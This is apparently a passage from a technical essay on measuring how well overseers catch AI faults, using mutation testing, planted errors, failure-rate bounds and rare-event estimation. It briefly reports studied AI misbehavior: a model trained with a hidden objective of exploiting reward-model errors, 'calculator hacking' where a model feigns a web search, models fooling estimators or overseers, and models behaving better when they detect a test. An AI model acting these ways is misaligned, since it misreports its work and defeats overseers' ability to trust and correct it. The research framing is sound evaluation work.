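The main example compares the code that verifies transactions in two cryptocurrencies. Bitcoin's tests covered 98.7% of the statements and caught about 76% of the mutants, a gap of 23 points. Algorand's covered 90% and caught 99.7%, a gap of about −10. Bitcoin's tests are better by coverage but worse by mutation score. The gaps suggest that Bitcoin's developers need stronger checks and Algorand's need tests that reach more code. Bitcoin also has automated tests that generate inputs in bulk. These covered about as much of the code but caught under 12% of the mutants,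 although two of the mutants they caught had escaped every other test.

Jain and colleagues also measured the gap in 45 large Java projects. Coverage and mutation score correlated at 0.76, but only because tests can't catch a mutant in code they never run. When the team counted only mutants in covered code, the correlation fell to 0.15. They then inspected by hand the 26 files with coverage above 80% and a mutation score below 20%. In 19, the tests lacked checks they should have had. The other seven were false alarms, caused for instance by mutants that changed only the wording of a log message.

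The refund review covers 100% of the agent's stated rule and catches 67% of the mutants, so its gap is 33 points. The overseer judged every case correctly, so it would be a mistake to read this gap as a need for more careful judging. The gap exists because the coverage figure comes from a list of conditions that omits amount and referral. Jain and colleagues' second version, the covered oracle gap, avoids this problem by counting only mutants of the covered parts. The review catches all four mutants of the receipt and flag conditions, so its covered gap is 0. The mistaken overseer who reads all sixteen cases has a gap of 17 points (100% − 83%), which does come from poor judging.

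Maton, Kapfhammer and McMinn (2026), in *Where Tests Fall Short*, define the oracle gap as the set of statements that the tests run but that don't affect whether any test passes. They compared three ways of finding these statements in 30 Java classes, and the methods disagreed enough that testers can't use them interchangeably. The fastest method deletes one statement at a time, or replaces its value, and checks whether the tests still pass. It took a median of 20 seconds per class, while the slowest took about 100 minutes. It also found the most poorly tested code. Tests caught a median of 32% of the mutants (small, deliberate code changes) in the statements it found, compared with 50% and 76% for the other two methods.

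Both studies are about code, and no one has tried measuring the oracle gap with people who read a model's reasons. But the deletion method would be easy to adapt. Somebody could remove one sentence at a time from an approved explanation and ask whether the overseer still approves it. If the overseer still approves a refund explanation after the sentence about the flag is removed, the approval did not depend on that sentence.

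### Planting errors in the text

An experimenter can plant a flaw in the model, so that it makes wrong decisions, or only in the text that the overseer reads. Planting errors in the text takes far less work, but it tests only whether the overseer notices them, not whether the right cases were chosen for review. The refund overseer might spot every error planted in the four explanations, and the agent would still be wrong about three kinds of request.

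Much of the recent work on planted errors in text is about AI systems that review scientific papers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and gave the papers to general-purpose models and two commercial review tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times found nothing new, so the improvement came from combining different systems. The eleven systems in the results made 3,641 comments in total, which is a lot to read, and Litvak didn't measure how many were false alarms.

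All seven errors that no system caught were omissions. For instance, Litvak deleted one paper's statement that the researchers had reported every measure and every exclusion. Without that statement, a careful reviewer would ask whether the researchers had picked the results they liked.

Waks and Glocker (2026), in *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, found a sharper contrast in a smaller experiment. They made eight pairs of study packages, each with a clean version and a version with one flaw, and gave them one at a time to 18 AI judges. In six pairs, the flaw was a contradiction within the package, such as a claim about patients everywhere based on evidence from a single site. Between 16 and 18 judges flagged each contradiction. In the other two pairs, the flaw was an omission. Only one judge noticed that a required file of results was missing, and only two noticed that the package didn't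 state how the researchers had divided the data.

However, the judges didn't approve the incomplete packages. In the 40 cases where a judge didn't flag a flaw, it either abstained, as the instructions allowed when information was insufficient, or didn't complete the run. An overseer who must either approve or reject can't abstain.

The judges may have been right to abstain. Waks and Glocker ask the reader to imagine two studies with identical packages, both missing a file that only one study's plan requires. Any reviewer who sees only the packages has to treat the two studies alike. A simple program that had the approved plans caught all eight flaws, but it also had a rule written for each one, so the comparison wasn't a fair test of the judges.

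Some omissions are easy to catch because the remaining text contradicts them. In *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports*, Salam, Stüwe and colleagues (2025) planted 397 errors in 100 reports and tested how well four models could find them. The models caught 83% of the missing or added words in the reports' conclusions, but only 70% of the errors in interpretation. A radiology report describes the findings before the conclusion, so a conclusion that is missing a "no" contradicts the findings. The researchers had also prompted the models to look for missing words.

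Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, found a similar dependence on outside information. They planted 357 errors in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning. A system that had to fetch and read the cited papers caught 47% of the misquoted citations in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 27%. Fetching the papers gave no advantage in machine learning, where the models seem to know the literature better. Three leading models given the same one-sentence prompt caught from 12% to 60% of the astrophysics errors, depending on the model.

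Planting errors by hand is slow, and free-flowing prose is hard to alter automatically in a controlled way. Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, avoided these problems by having models fill in a structured record when they looked for security flaws in code. The record lists the operations on the computer's memory, their order and the conclusion. The researchers then wrote 13 mutation operators, rules that each plant one kind of error, for example by dropping a step, inventing a variable or reversing the verdict.

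GPT-4.1, an older model, was one of three that judged the altered records. It detected between 86% and 100% of the reversed verdicts, depending on the type of security flaw, but only 10% to 44% of the errors planted by adding or dropping steps. A Mistral model detected at least 94% of those step errors with almost no false alarms, which shows that not all judges share the weakness. The paper's figures for this kind of error are inconsistent, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

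An overseer reading a refund explanation is in much the same position as Waks and Glocker's judges. To notice that the explanation omits the referral, the overseer would need to know that referrals affect the agent, which is what the review was supposed to find out.

### Human reviewers and planted errors

Researchers used planted errors to test people, mainly reviewers for medical journals, long before they used them to test AI systems. *Keep calm and carry on* describes an experiment in which researchers put nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers and sent them to more than 600 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper. On average, they found about three of the nine major errors, or slightly fewer. According to *Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing*, several studies of this kind found that no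 reviewer caught every error and some caught none.

These results look worse than those of the best AI reviewers, but the papers and errors were different, and a busy volunteer may read less thoroughly than a model told to find mistakes. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a study in which Gertz and colleagues gave the same 200 radiology reports to GPT-4 and to radiologists.

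| Material | Reviewers | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Three medical papers | *BMJ* reviewers | 29% to 33% of major errors, on average |
| Ten psychology papers | Eleven AI systems | 30% to 71% |
| Radiology reports | Senior radiologists | 89.3% |
| The same reports | GPT-4 | 82.7% |
| The same reports | Attending radiologists and residents | 80.0% |

GPT-4 did about as well as the less senior doctors and took 3.5 seconds per report, while the fastest person took 25. Models don't do this well on every kind of error. *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors* tested two later models on 1,024 reports with errors such as impossible findings and unsuitable recommendations, and reported that both failed to detect clinically relevant errors.

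People also have trouble with omissions, as participants did in Park and colleagues' experiment on moral reasoning. Medical reviewers miss many omissions that nobody planted. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which they identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomized trials.

Giving reviewers a list of what a report should contain seems to help. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, junior researchers using an online tool based on CONSORT, the standard checklist for reporting trials, detected inadequate reporting more accurately than the journals' usual process did. They had also received training, so the checklist may not explain the whole difference. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* notes that other attempts to improve peer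 review have had mixed results.

Journals can write such a checklist because they know what a trial report should contain. The shop could require the agent to list the receipt, flag, amount and referral in every explanation and say whether each one mattered. The overseer would then notice if the agent left one out, but would still have to trust its claim that the referral made no difference.

### Planting a behavior in the model

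To test how reviewers choose cases as well as how they read them, an experimenter has to change what the model does. The experimenter usually trains a copy of the model to have a hidden habit, then asks people who don't know the habit to investigate. Each copy is a mutant in the original sense, and it survives if the investigators never try an input that triggers the habit, or if they see the result but don't find it suspicious.

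Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran an experiment of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit the errors of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They first taught it about these errors through documents, then trained it to exploit some of them. It also exploited others that its training had never rewarded. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found the objective by searching the training data, examining the model's internal activity and trying revealing prompts. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and did not find the objective.

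An overseer who reads and approves a model's reasoning has about as much access as the fourth team. A single team's failure is weak evidence about how often such overseers would fail, but it fits Staats and colleagues' point that an oracle can use only what it can observe. The teams were also looking for something wrong, whereas an overseer reviewing a routine sample may expect to find nothing.

In mutation-testing terms, this experiment had one mutant and four reviewers. It gives some idea of how hard that objective was to find, but little idea of what share of hidden objectives a team would find. A proper mutation score would need many different implanted behaviors, including some as mundane as the refund agent's tendency to favor referrals. Each would require a training run, whereas the refund overseer's six mutants required none because each was a line of logic.

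### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

A reviewer might do well on planted flaws because they are artificial, and that success may not carry over to ordinary flaws. Karvonen and colleagues found that tools which had helped auditors find implanted habits did not help explain models' ordinary mistakes.

Hu and colleagues checked whether planted errors resemble natural ones. They took 3,000 unaltered records from six models and asked three other models to list any errors they saw, without suggesting categories. The judges used 324 labels, 313 of which fitted the kinds of error that the mutation operators plant. Most of the rest were formatting mistakes or remarks about a single function. The operators therefore seem to cover the kinds of error that AI judges notice. But the list leaves out any natural error that all three judges overlooked, and these judges were poor at noticing some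 kinds. Two errors of the same kind can also differ greatly in how hard they are to spot.

Whoever plants the flaws largely decides how hard they are to find. The models caught nearly everything in Litvak's first set, so Litvak made it harder, partly by deleting text. The best system's 71% therefore partly reflects how hard Litvak chose to make the test. Comparisons between reviewers on the same set are more trustworthy, as long as the differences aren't small. Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors at three levels, from subtle to blatant, and reported each separately. Most systems caught more of the blatant ones. They also gave every reviewer clean copies of the papers, and for most systems fewer than 10% of the objections to those copies were false alarms.

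The mix of flaws affects the score as much as their difficulty does. The refund review scored 67% because it caught all four slips and missed both additions. With two slips and four additions, it would have scored 33%. A fairer figure would be 90% if nine in ten real faults were slips, or 10% if one in ten were. Litvak spread the errors evenly over categories and concedes that nobody knows how common each category is in real papers. Until that is known, separate scores for slips and additions are more useful than an average of the two.

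Some planted flaws also turn out not to be flaws. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, built 1,858 pairs of research proposals, each an original and a copy with one weakness planted in its method. From a sample that people checked, they estimate that 86% of the pairs are valid. The other 14% are a bit like equivalent mutants, because a reviewer who fails to prefer the original may have missed nothing. Claude Opus 5 picked the original in both presentation orders for 77.9% of the pairs, compared with 25% expected from guessing. When models chose the flawed version, they often praised it for being more specific or more conventional, and sometimes the detail they praised was the flaw.

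### What twelve planted flaws can show

Planted flaws take so much work to make that many studies use only a few. To test whether an automated scorer of code reviews was too lenient, Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, mixed 12 false claims with 12 real ones. The scorer rejected all 12 false claims, kept 11 of the real ones and did not reject the other. A perfect record on 12 false claims doesn't rule out a substantial miss rate. A scorer that caught only three-quarters of false claims would catch 12 in a row about 3% of the time, since 0.75¹² ≈ 0.03. Kwon therefore reports a catch rate of 100% with a lower bound of 75%.

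The bound rises slowly as the overseer catches more planted flaws. An overseer who catches 95% of them has about a 5% chance of catching 59 in a row, so supporting a claim of 95% would take roughly 59 catches without a miss. Even then, the claim would cover only flaws like the planted ones, so a refund overseer who caught 59 garbled versions of the receipt and flag rule would have learned nothing about referrals.

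Repeated reviews of the same flaws are a poor substitute for reviews of new ones. In another part of the study, Kwon ran several review methods three times on each of eight pieces of code with planted defects. One method found the defect in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14. If the runs were independent, a difference that large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. But a method that found a defect once usually found it all three times, so the 24 runs were closer to eight independent observations. When Kwon treated each piece of code as one observation, the probability rose to about 6%, and Kwon withdrew the claim that the methods differed. The same caution applies to Waks and Glocker's 144 judgments of flawed packages, which covered only eight flaws, two of them omissions.

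## Estimating the flaws that remain after approval

A catch rate for planted flaws measures how well the review finds flaws. The overseer still has to estimate the flaws that remain in the model. That estimate could be the number of remaining faults, the chance that the model decides the next case in real use wrongly, or the chance that the next case is of a kind nobody has reviewed. For example, the refund agent has one fault. If all sixteen cases are equally common in real use, the agent has a 3 in 16 chance (about 19%) of deciding the next request wrongly, and there is a 75% chance that the next request is one of the twelve the overseer never read.

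A low value for one of these quantities doesn't guarantee a low value for another. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Removing all of those faults would not have made the systems noticeably more reliable. The refund agent has only one fault, but it spoils 19% of the agent's decisions.

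### The chance that the next case fails

Let *p* be the chance that a case from real use goes wrong. Suppose the overseer draws *n* cases at random, judges every one correctly and approves them all. If the draws are independent, the probability of this clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes a clean result only 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

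After 300 approvals, the upper bound on the model's failure rate is 1%. The true rate may be far lower, but a model that failed more than 1% of the time would have had less than a 5% chance of being approved all 300 times.

A short review rules out very little. The approximation is poor for so few cases, but the exact bound after four approvals is 53%. The refund agent passes a review of four random requests 44% of the time, because (13/16)⁴ ≈ 0.44. A review needs 15 random requests to reduce that chance below 5%.

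The number of reviews needed depends on how often the agent fails, so an agent with the same failure rate and a billion possible cases would also need 15. Random sampling therefore still works when the reviews cover almost none of the possible inputs, and the overseer doesn't have to know which facts matter.

The formula overstates the evidence from cases that resemble one another. Kwon found no errors in 178 claims made by an automated code reviewer, which would normally put the error rate below about 2%. But the claims came from repeated reviews of the same eight pieces of code, and the checking was incomplete, so Kwon declined to use that figure as a bound. Similarly, twenty replies from one long conversation give an overseer less evidence than twenty replies from separate conversations.

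### Correcting for the overseer's mistakes

If the overseer notices only a share *d* of failures, each review exposes a failure with probability *pd* instead of *p*, and the bound becomes 3/(*nd*). With 300 approvals and *d* = 0.7, the bound rises from 1% to 1.4%. In the refund example, an overseer who reviews four random requests and notices half of failures will miss the fault 67% of the time instead of 44%.

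The number of approvals needed for a given bound rises in the same proportion:

| Share of failures the overseer notices | Approvals for a bound of 1% | For 0.1% | For 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 70% | 430 | 4,300 | 43,000 |
| 39.4% | 760 | 7,600 | 76,000 |

The last row uses the rate at which Park and colleagues' participants noticed omissions in moral reasoning.

An overseer can estimate *d* with planted flaws. One who catches 59 in a row could use *d* = 0.95, which gives a bound of about 1.05% after 300 approvals. Estimating *d* and calculating the bound each have a 5% chance of misleading the overseer, who can therefore have 90% confidence in the combined result rather than 95%.

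An average catch rate can also hide a kind of failure that the overseer never notices. For the overseer who thinks the shop wants to pay large, referred requests, *d* is 0 for every failure the agent has, so no number of approvals puts an upper limit on the failure rate. Even a kind of failure that the overseer notices only rarely matters more as the review goes on, because developers fix the failures the overseer catches and leave the others.

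So far the overseer has approved everything. If the overseer objects to some cases, a few of those objections may be false alarms. Let *f* be the share of correct cases that the overseer rejects and *r* the share of all cases that the overseer rejects. Then *r* = *pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*, and solving for the failure rate gives

*p* = (*r* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

Park and colleagues' participants reported an error in 15.5% of sound chains of reasoning. Suppose such readers objected to 20% of a model's chains of reasoning. If the flaws were contradictions, which participants noticed 69.0% of the time, the estimated flaw rate would be about 8%. If the flaws were omissions, which they noticed less often, it would be about 19%. To estimate the flaw rate from objections, the overseer therefore has to know which kind of flaw the model tends to produce.

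### Drawing cases from real use

All these formulas require cases drawn at random from real use. The refund overseer could approve 300 small, unreferred requests and calculate a bound of 1%, while the agent still failed 19% of the time. That bound would be correct only for small, unreferred requests, and the overseer wants to know about all requests.

Zhu and colleagues call random testing representative if the tester draws each input as often as it occurs in operation, and nonrepresentative otherwise. Giving all sixteen refund cases an equal chance would be nonrepresentative in most shops. If only 2% of customers' requests were large and referred, and half of those deserved a refund, the agent would fail 1% of the time in use instead of 19%.

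Hand-picked cases are still the best way to find a fault that somebody suspects. One large, referred request without a receipt exposes the refund agent's fault, whereas an overseer sampling the shop's real requests would have to review about 70 for an even chance of seeing it. But hand-picked cases don't show how often customers will run into that fault, and an agent that passes them may still have other faults that customers run into often.

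Before its release, a model has no real conversations to sample. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI used conversations from the previous model instead. The researchers cut each conversation off after a user message and had the new model write the next reply. Graders based on GPT-5 then counted replies with any of 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as hateful content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool. After the release, the researchers applied the same graders to the new model's real conversations.

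For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When the rate of some kind of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time. Predictions based on a set of difficult prompts, which OpenAI had chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave, were correct 54% of the time. This is direct evidence that random cases are better than hand-picked ones for estimating rates.

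For GPT-5.4, a much simpler forecast, that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one, did about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which is where forecasts are most needed.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 instances per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments. They calculate that if the two had matched perfectly, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

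The same graders measured both the forecast and the outcome, so both omit any misbehavior the graders can't recognize. Good agreement between the two is evidence that the sample was representative, but not that the graders were right.

### Very low failure rates

Random sampling becomes impractical when even rare failures are unacceptable. Littlewood and Strigini discuss an often-quoted requirement that civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

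They then calculate what a clean record can establish. Suppose an observer starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate and watches it run for *t₀* hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is

*t₀* / (*t₀* + *t*).

When *t* equals *t₀*, this probability is one half. An observer who wants even odds that a system will run for a billion hours without failing must already have watched it run that long without failing, which takes about 114,000 years on one machine. If we count cases instead of hours, 300 approvals give even odds that the next 300 cases contain no failure, but only about a 3% chance that the next 10,000 contain none.

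Finding and fixing failures helps less as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini report on the testing of a command and control system in which programmers fixed each failure as it appeared. After 40 failures, the estimated average time to the next one was 289 units of running time. After 130 failures, it was 1,054, less than four times as long, although total testing time had grown almost twelvefold. The faults that cause failures most often tend to be found first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the system less.

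An observer who starts with a strong opinion needs less testing, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that opinion. In one example, a system must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but the tester can run it for only a thousand. To conclude that the system meets the requirement, the tester essentially has to believe that it does before testing starts.

A developer's record is one possible basis for such a belief. If a developer's last *n* products all met the standard, and the observer had no earlier opinion, the probability that the next one will meet it is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After eight successes, that is 90%. The calculation assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two programs are. The same difficulty arises when a company trains a new model with a new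 method.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends testing with random cases but notes that extremely high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way. A language model that answers a million questions a day with a failure rate of one in a million fails about once a day. Showing that its failure rate is no higher than that would take three million approvals without a mistake by the model or the overseer.

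### Counting the faults that remain

Planted flaws can also help estimate how many natural ones a review has missed, a method software engineers call error seeding. Suppose somebody plants 100 errors in a long report, and a reviewer finds 71 of them along with 12 errors that nobody planted. If the reviewer is equally good at finding both kinds, the 12 are about 71% of the natural errors, so there were 12/0.71 ≈ 17 in all and about five remain.

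The estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as natural ones, but Zhu and colleagues report that this has proved untrue in general. If the reviewer is only half as likely to find a natural error as a planted one, the report has about 34 natural errors, of which 22 remain.

Error seeding can't give a useful estimate of the remaining faults if the review finds no natural ones. The refund overseer caught four of six planted faults (67%) and found no natural faults in the agent. Dividing zero by 67% gives an estimate of zero natural faults, but the agent has one.

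With two reviewers, nobody has to plant anything. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 flaws and the other, working separately, finds 15, of which 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's 20. If that reviewer finds half of all flaws, then 15 is half of the total, and the total is

20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

The two lists contain 25 different flaws, so five remain. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, then count the marked ones in a second catch. Error seeding works the same way, with planted flaws in place of marked animals.

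The reviewers must not influence each other, and each flaw should be about equally easy to find. Suppose a text has 40 flaws, half of them obvious and half subtle, and each of two reviewers finds an obvious flaw 80% of the time and a subtle one 20% of the time. On average, each reviewer will find 20 flaws, 13.6 of them will be on both lists, and the estimate will be about 29 instead of 40. The lists overlap heavily because both reviewers find most of the obvious flaws, and this makes it look as if they have found nearly all the flaws in the text.

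A flaw that neither reviewer can recognize doesn't affect the estimate. If ten more omissions were invisible to both, the true total would be 50 and the estimate would still be about 29.

Reviewers who work independently can still miss the same flaws. Littlewood and Strigini describe this effect in programs that separate teams wrote from the same specification. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too, even if the teams never spoke. Language models used as reviewers may share even more misses, since they often learn from similar text. In Litvak's experiment, all the systems missed some of the same omissions.

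When two reviewers specialize, the estimate will be too high because their lists of flaws will barely overlap. For example, one may read mainly for arithmetic and the other for missing evidence. An overseer who doesn't know whether the reviewers specialize or share blind spots can't tell whether the estimate is too high or too low.

These methods work better on a finished text, such as a proof or a report, than on a model. Two reviewers of a text can usually agree on whether they have found the same wrong step. Counting a model's faults requires deciding whether two bad answers come from the same tendency or from different ones, which is much harder.

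### Kinds of case that nobody has reviewed

An overseer who sorts reviewed cases by reasoning pattern can estimate how often new patterns will turn up. Suppose the overseer reviews 500 randomly chosen cases and 15 patterns appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, puts the probability that the next case follows a pattern not yet seen at 15/500, or 3%.

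We can see why by setting aside each of the 500 cases in turn and checking whether its pattern appears among the other 499. It does for 485 cases. The other 15 have unique patterns, so 15 times out of 500, the case set aside would have been new to someone who had read only the rest.

Like the failure bound, the estimate requires random draws from real use, and it depends on how finely the overseer sorts cases. If the refund agent's overseer sorts requests by receipt and flag, the estimate will soon fall to zero, because there are only four kinds and each will have come up more than once. If the overseer distinguishes every difference in wording, nearly every case will be new. Sorting by a model's stated reasons groups cases with the same stated reasons as one kind, even if their unstated influences differ.

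The chance of failure may be higher or lower than the 3% chance of a new pattern, because the model may fail on familiar patterns or handle new ones correctly. But if the overseer has good grounds to think the model is right on every pattern already seen, 3% is an estimate of the most that new patterns could add to the chance of failure.

Software testers have borrowed this idea for fuzzing, in which one program feeds another huge numbers of generated inputs. In 2018, Marcel Böhme proposed that testers treat the behaviors they discover as species and estimate how likely the next input is to reveal a new one. But many fuzzers concentrate on inputs similar to those that revealed something new, so the chance of finding a given error changes as the search continues. In 2021, Böhme and colleagues found that the ordinary estimators then substantially underestimate the remaining risk, and they published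 a correction. An overseer who follows up suspicious cases by choosing similar ones also changes the odds, and should keep those cases out of the estimate.

Williams and colleagues used about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 to calculate an upper limit on how common an unseen kind of misbehavior could be. They assumed that their automated audit would detect any new kind that appeared at least ten times. A kind that occurs in 0.00286% of replies would appear about 20 times in that sample, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Allowing for up to ten unknown kinds brings the total chance of missing one to 5%. The audit found no new kind, so they concluded that none occurred in more than 0.00286% of replies.

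The weak point is the assumption about the audit. The main support for this assumption is a retrospective test on an earlier model, which showed that the audit would have found calculator hacking before release. Calculator hacking was one fairly common kind of misbehavior. Another kind that the audit couldn't recognize could be far more common than the bound allows.

### Forecasting from cases that haven't failed

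Some approved cases may have come close to failing, but a clean review doesn't show which ones. Because models sample their answers, a question that got a good answer once might get a bad one if it were asked a thousand times. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses these near misses to forecast failures in larger samples.

The researchers call the probability that a question produces some unwanted behavior its elicitation probability. Most of the risk in a large deployment often comes from the few questions with the highest values, and they found that these values grow in a regular way with the number of questions. If *Q(n)* is the elicitation probability that only one question in *n* reaches, then for large *n* a graph of −log(−log *Q(n)*) against log *n* is roughly a straight line. They fit the line to the ten highest values in a small sample and extend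 it to larger *n*.

For example, suppose that among 1,000 questions, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. The negative logarithm of the probability falls by a third between these two levels, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of questions, one question in 10,000 will reach about 5% and one in 100,000 about 13%. An overseer who had read one answer to each of the 1,000 questions might well have seen nothing wrong.

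Jones and colleagues tested this mainly with Claude models and requests for dangerous chemical or biological information. They used 900 questions to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. A simpler method that fitted a bell-shaped curve to the whole sample gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time, which is worse for safety.

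A factor of ten is a wide margin, and most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular sentence because that took little compute. The method also forecast well in a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers, and in another that used multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many questions as the sample, but the researchers never tested the method on a deployment whose kinds of questions differed from the sample's.

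The forecasts need elicitation probabilities, and measuring a small one by ordinary sampling takes many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to reduce that number. The method alters a copy of the model to make harmful answers more likely, samples from the copy, and weights each answer to correct for the alteration. If the copy is 100 times as likely as the original to write some harmful answer, that answer counts as one hundredth of a failure. In tests on small open models, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers.

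Their results also suggest that one approved answer reveals little about the next. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose its most likely next word. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Ordinary rewording also made a large difference. For one request about spreading prejudice, Phi-4's estimated chance of complying was about one in a million, but it was 19% for the worst of 25 rewordings.

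The method requires access to the model's weights and a second model to judge which answers are harmful. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single questions and on models that don't reason at length before answering, so its accuracy on long chains of thought is unknown.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Some failures are so rare that even near misses are hard to find. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for estimating how often random input would make a very small language model, with one to four layers, choose a particular next token. They picked tokens whose true probability was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times, whereas they used about four billion runs to find the true probabilities.

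One group of methods used importance sampling to search for inputs that produced the token. Another, activation extrapolation, used the numbers inside the model on ordinary inputs to estimate how often those numbers would reach the region that produces the token. Both groups beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling has to find at least one example of the failure, and Wu and Hilton remained interested in extrapolation because it might work when nobody can find one.

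*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) continued this work, still with small models. It found that searches through possible inputs often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Its own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. Suppose a model's internal state must pass through six stages to reach failure, and one in ten of the cases that reach each stage gets through it. The probability of failure is then one in a million, but a sampler can estimate each stage separately.

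The new method was often more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but an older method that tended to overestimate did better when underestimates were penalized heavily. An overseer deciding whether to release a model has reason to prefer the older, more cautious method.

Step-by-step estimation can also work without access to a model's internals. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applied it to ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sometimes with as few as 200 evaluations. The researchers measured how often artificial strings of tokens led to extremely long answers and, in the open models, extreme repetition. Both behaviors are easy to score automatically, unlike bad reasoning. The researchers say their probabilities are meant for comparing models under controlled conditions and don't estimate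 how often real users would see the behavior.

### Estimating behavior from a model's structure

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is trying to estimate failure rates without relying on samples of a model's behavior. For the refund agent, the estimate could be calculated from its rule, which fails when A and S both hold and no refund is due. If each fact is equally likely to be true or false, the probability of failure is 1/2 × 1/2 × 3/4, or 3/16.

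ARC's essay *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* calls such an estimate mechanistic and explains the idea with prime numbers. Suppose we want to know what share of the numbers below about a billion have an even number of prime factors. Someone who samples 1,000 of them might find that 520 do and estimate 52%. A mechanistic estimate starts from a reason to expect about half and uses the 1,000 checks only as information about those 1,000 numbers, so it stays very close to 50%. This method avoids assuming that unchecked cases resemble checked ones, which an overseer does assume when extending approval to unread cases. That assumption would fail for a model that behaved well only under review.

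ARC hopes to monitor a model's training, record the structure it acquires, and use that record to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe. Developers would then train the model until the estimate was acceptably low. This training could teach the model to fool the estimator, just as using an overseer's approval as a reward could teach it to fool the overseer, so ARC wants an estimator that a model can't learn to fool.

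The program is still far from that point. Its best result is a method that calculates the average output of simple neural networks whose inputs follow a bell curve. The method is more efficient than sampling when accuracy is averaged over networks with random weights. Training gives the weights a structure that random weights lack, and ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem in which an estimator has to use such structure. The essay calls continued failure on this "a huge red flag". It adds that the group has spent very little time on real-world inputs, so no overseer can use the approach on a working language model yet.

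### Changes in use and in the model

Every estimate from a sample describes one model in one pattern of use. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system's reliability differs greatly between sites, and that nobody knows how to convert a figure for one environment into a figure for another.

If a change in use makes no kind of case more than *k* times as common, the failure rate can't rise by more than a factor of *k*. Suppose the refund overseer has a bound of 1% from 300 random requests, and the shop then opens a telephone desk that makes large, referred requests ten times as common. If no other kind of request becomes more than ten times as common, the new bound is 10%. If the desk brings in a kind of request that customers never made before, this method gives no bound.

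The way people use a model can change without any obvious event. Williams and colleagues found that the typical rate of misbehavior varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next, though OpenAI's adjustments to the models' instructions may account for some of this. They suggest drawing cases from the most recent conversations available. They also tried a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, which outsiders could use without OpenAI's private data. Forecasts based on it were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

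The estimates also fail if a model can recognize a test and behaves better in it than in ordinary use.

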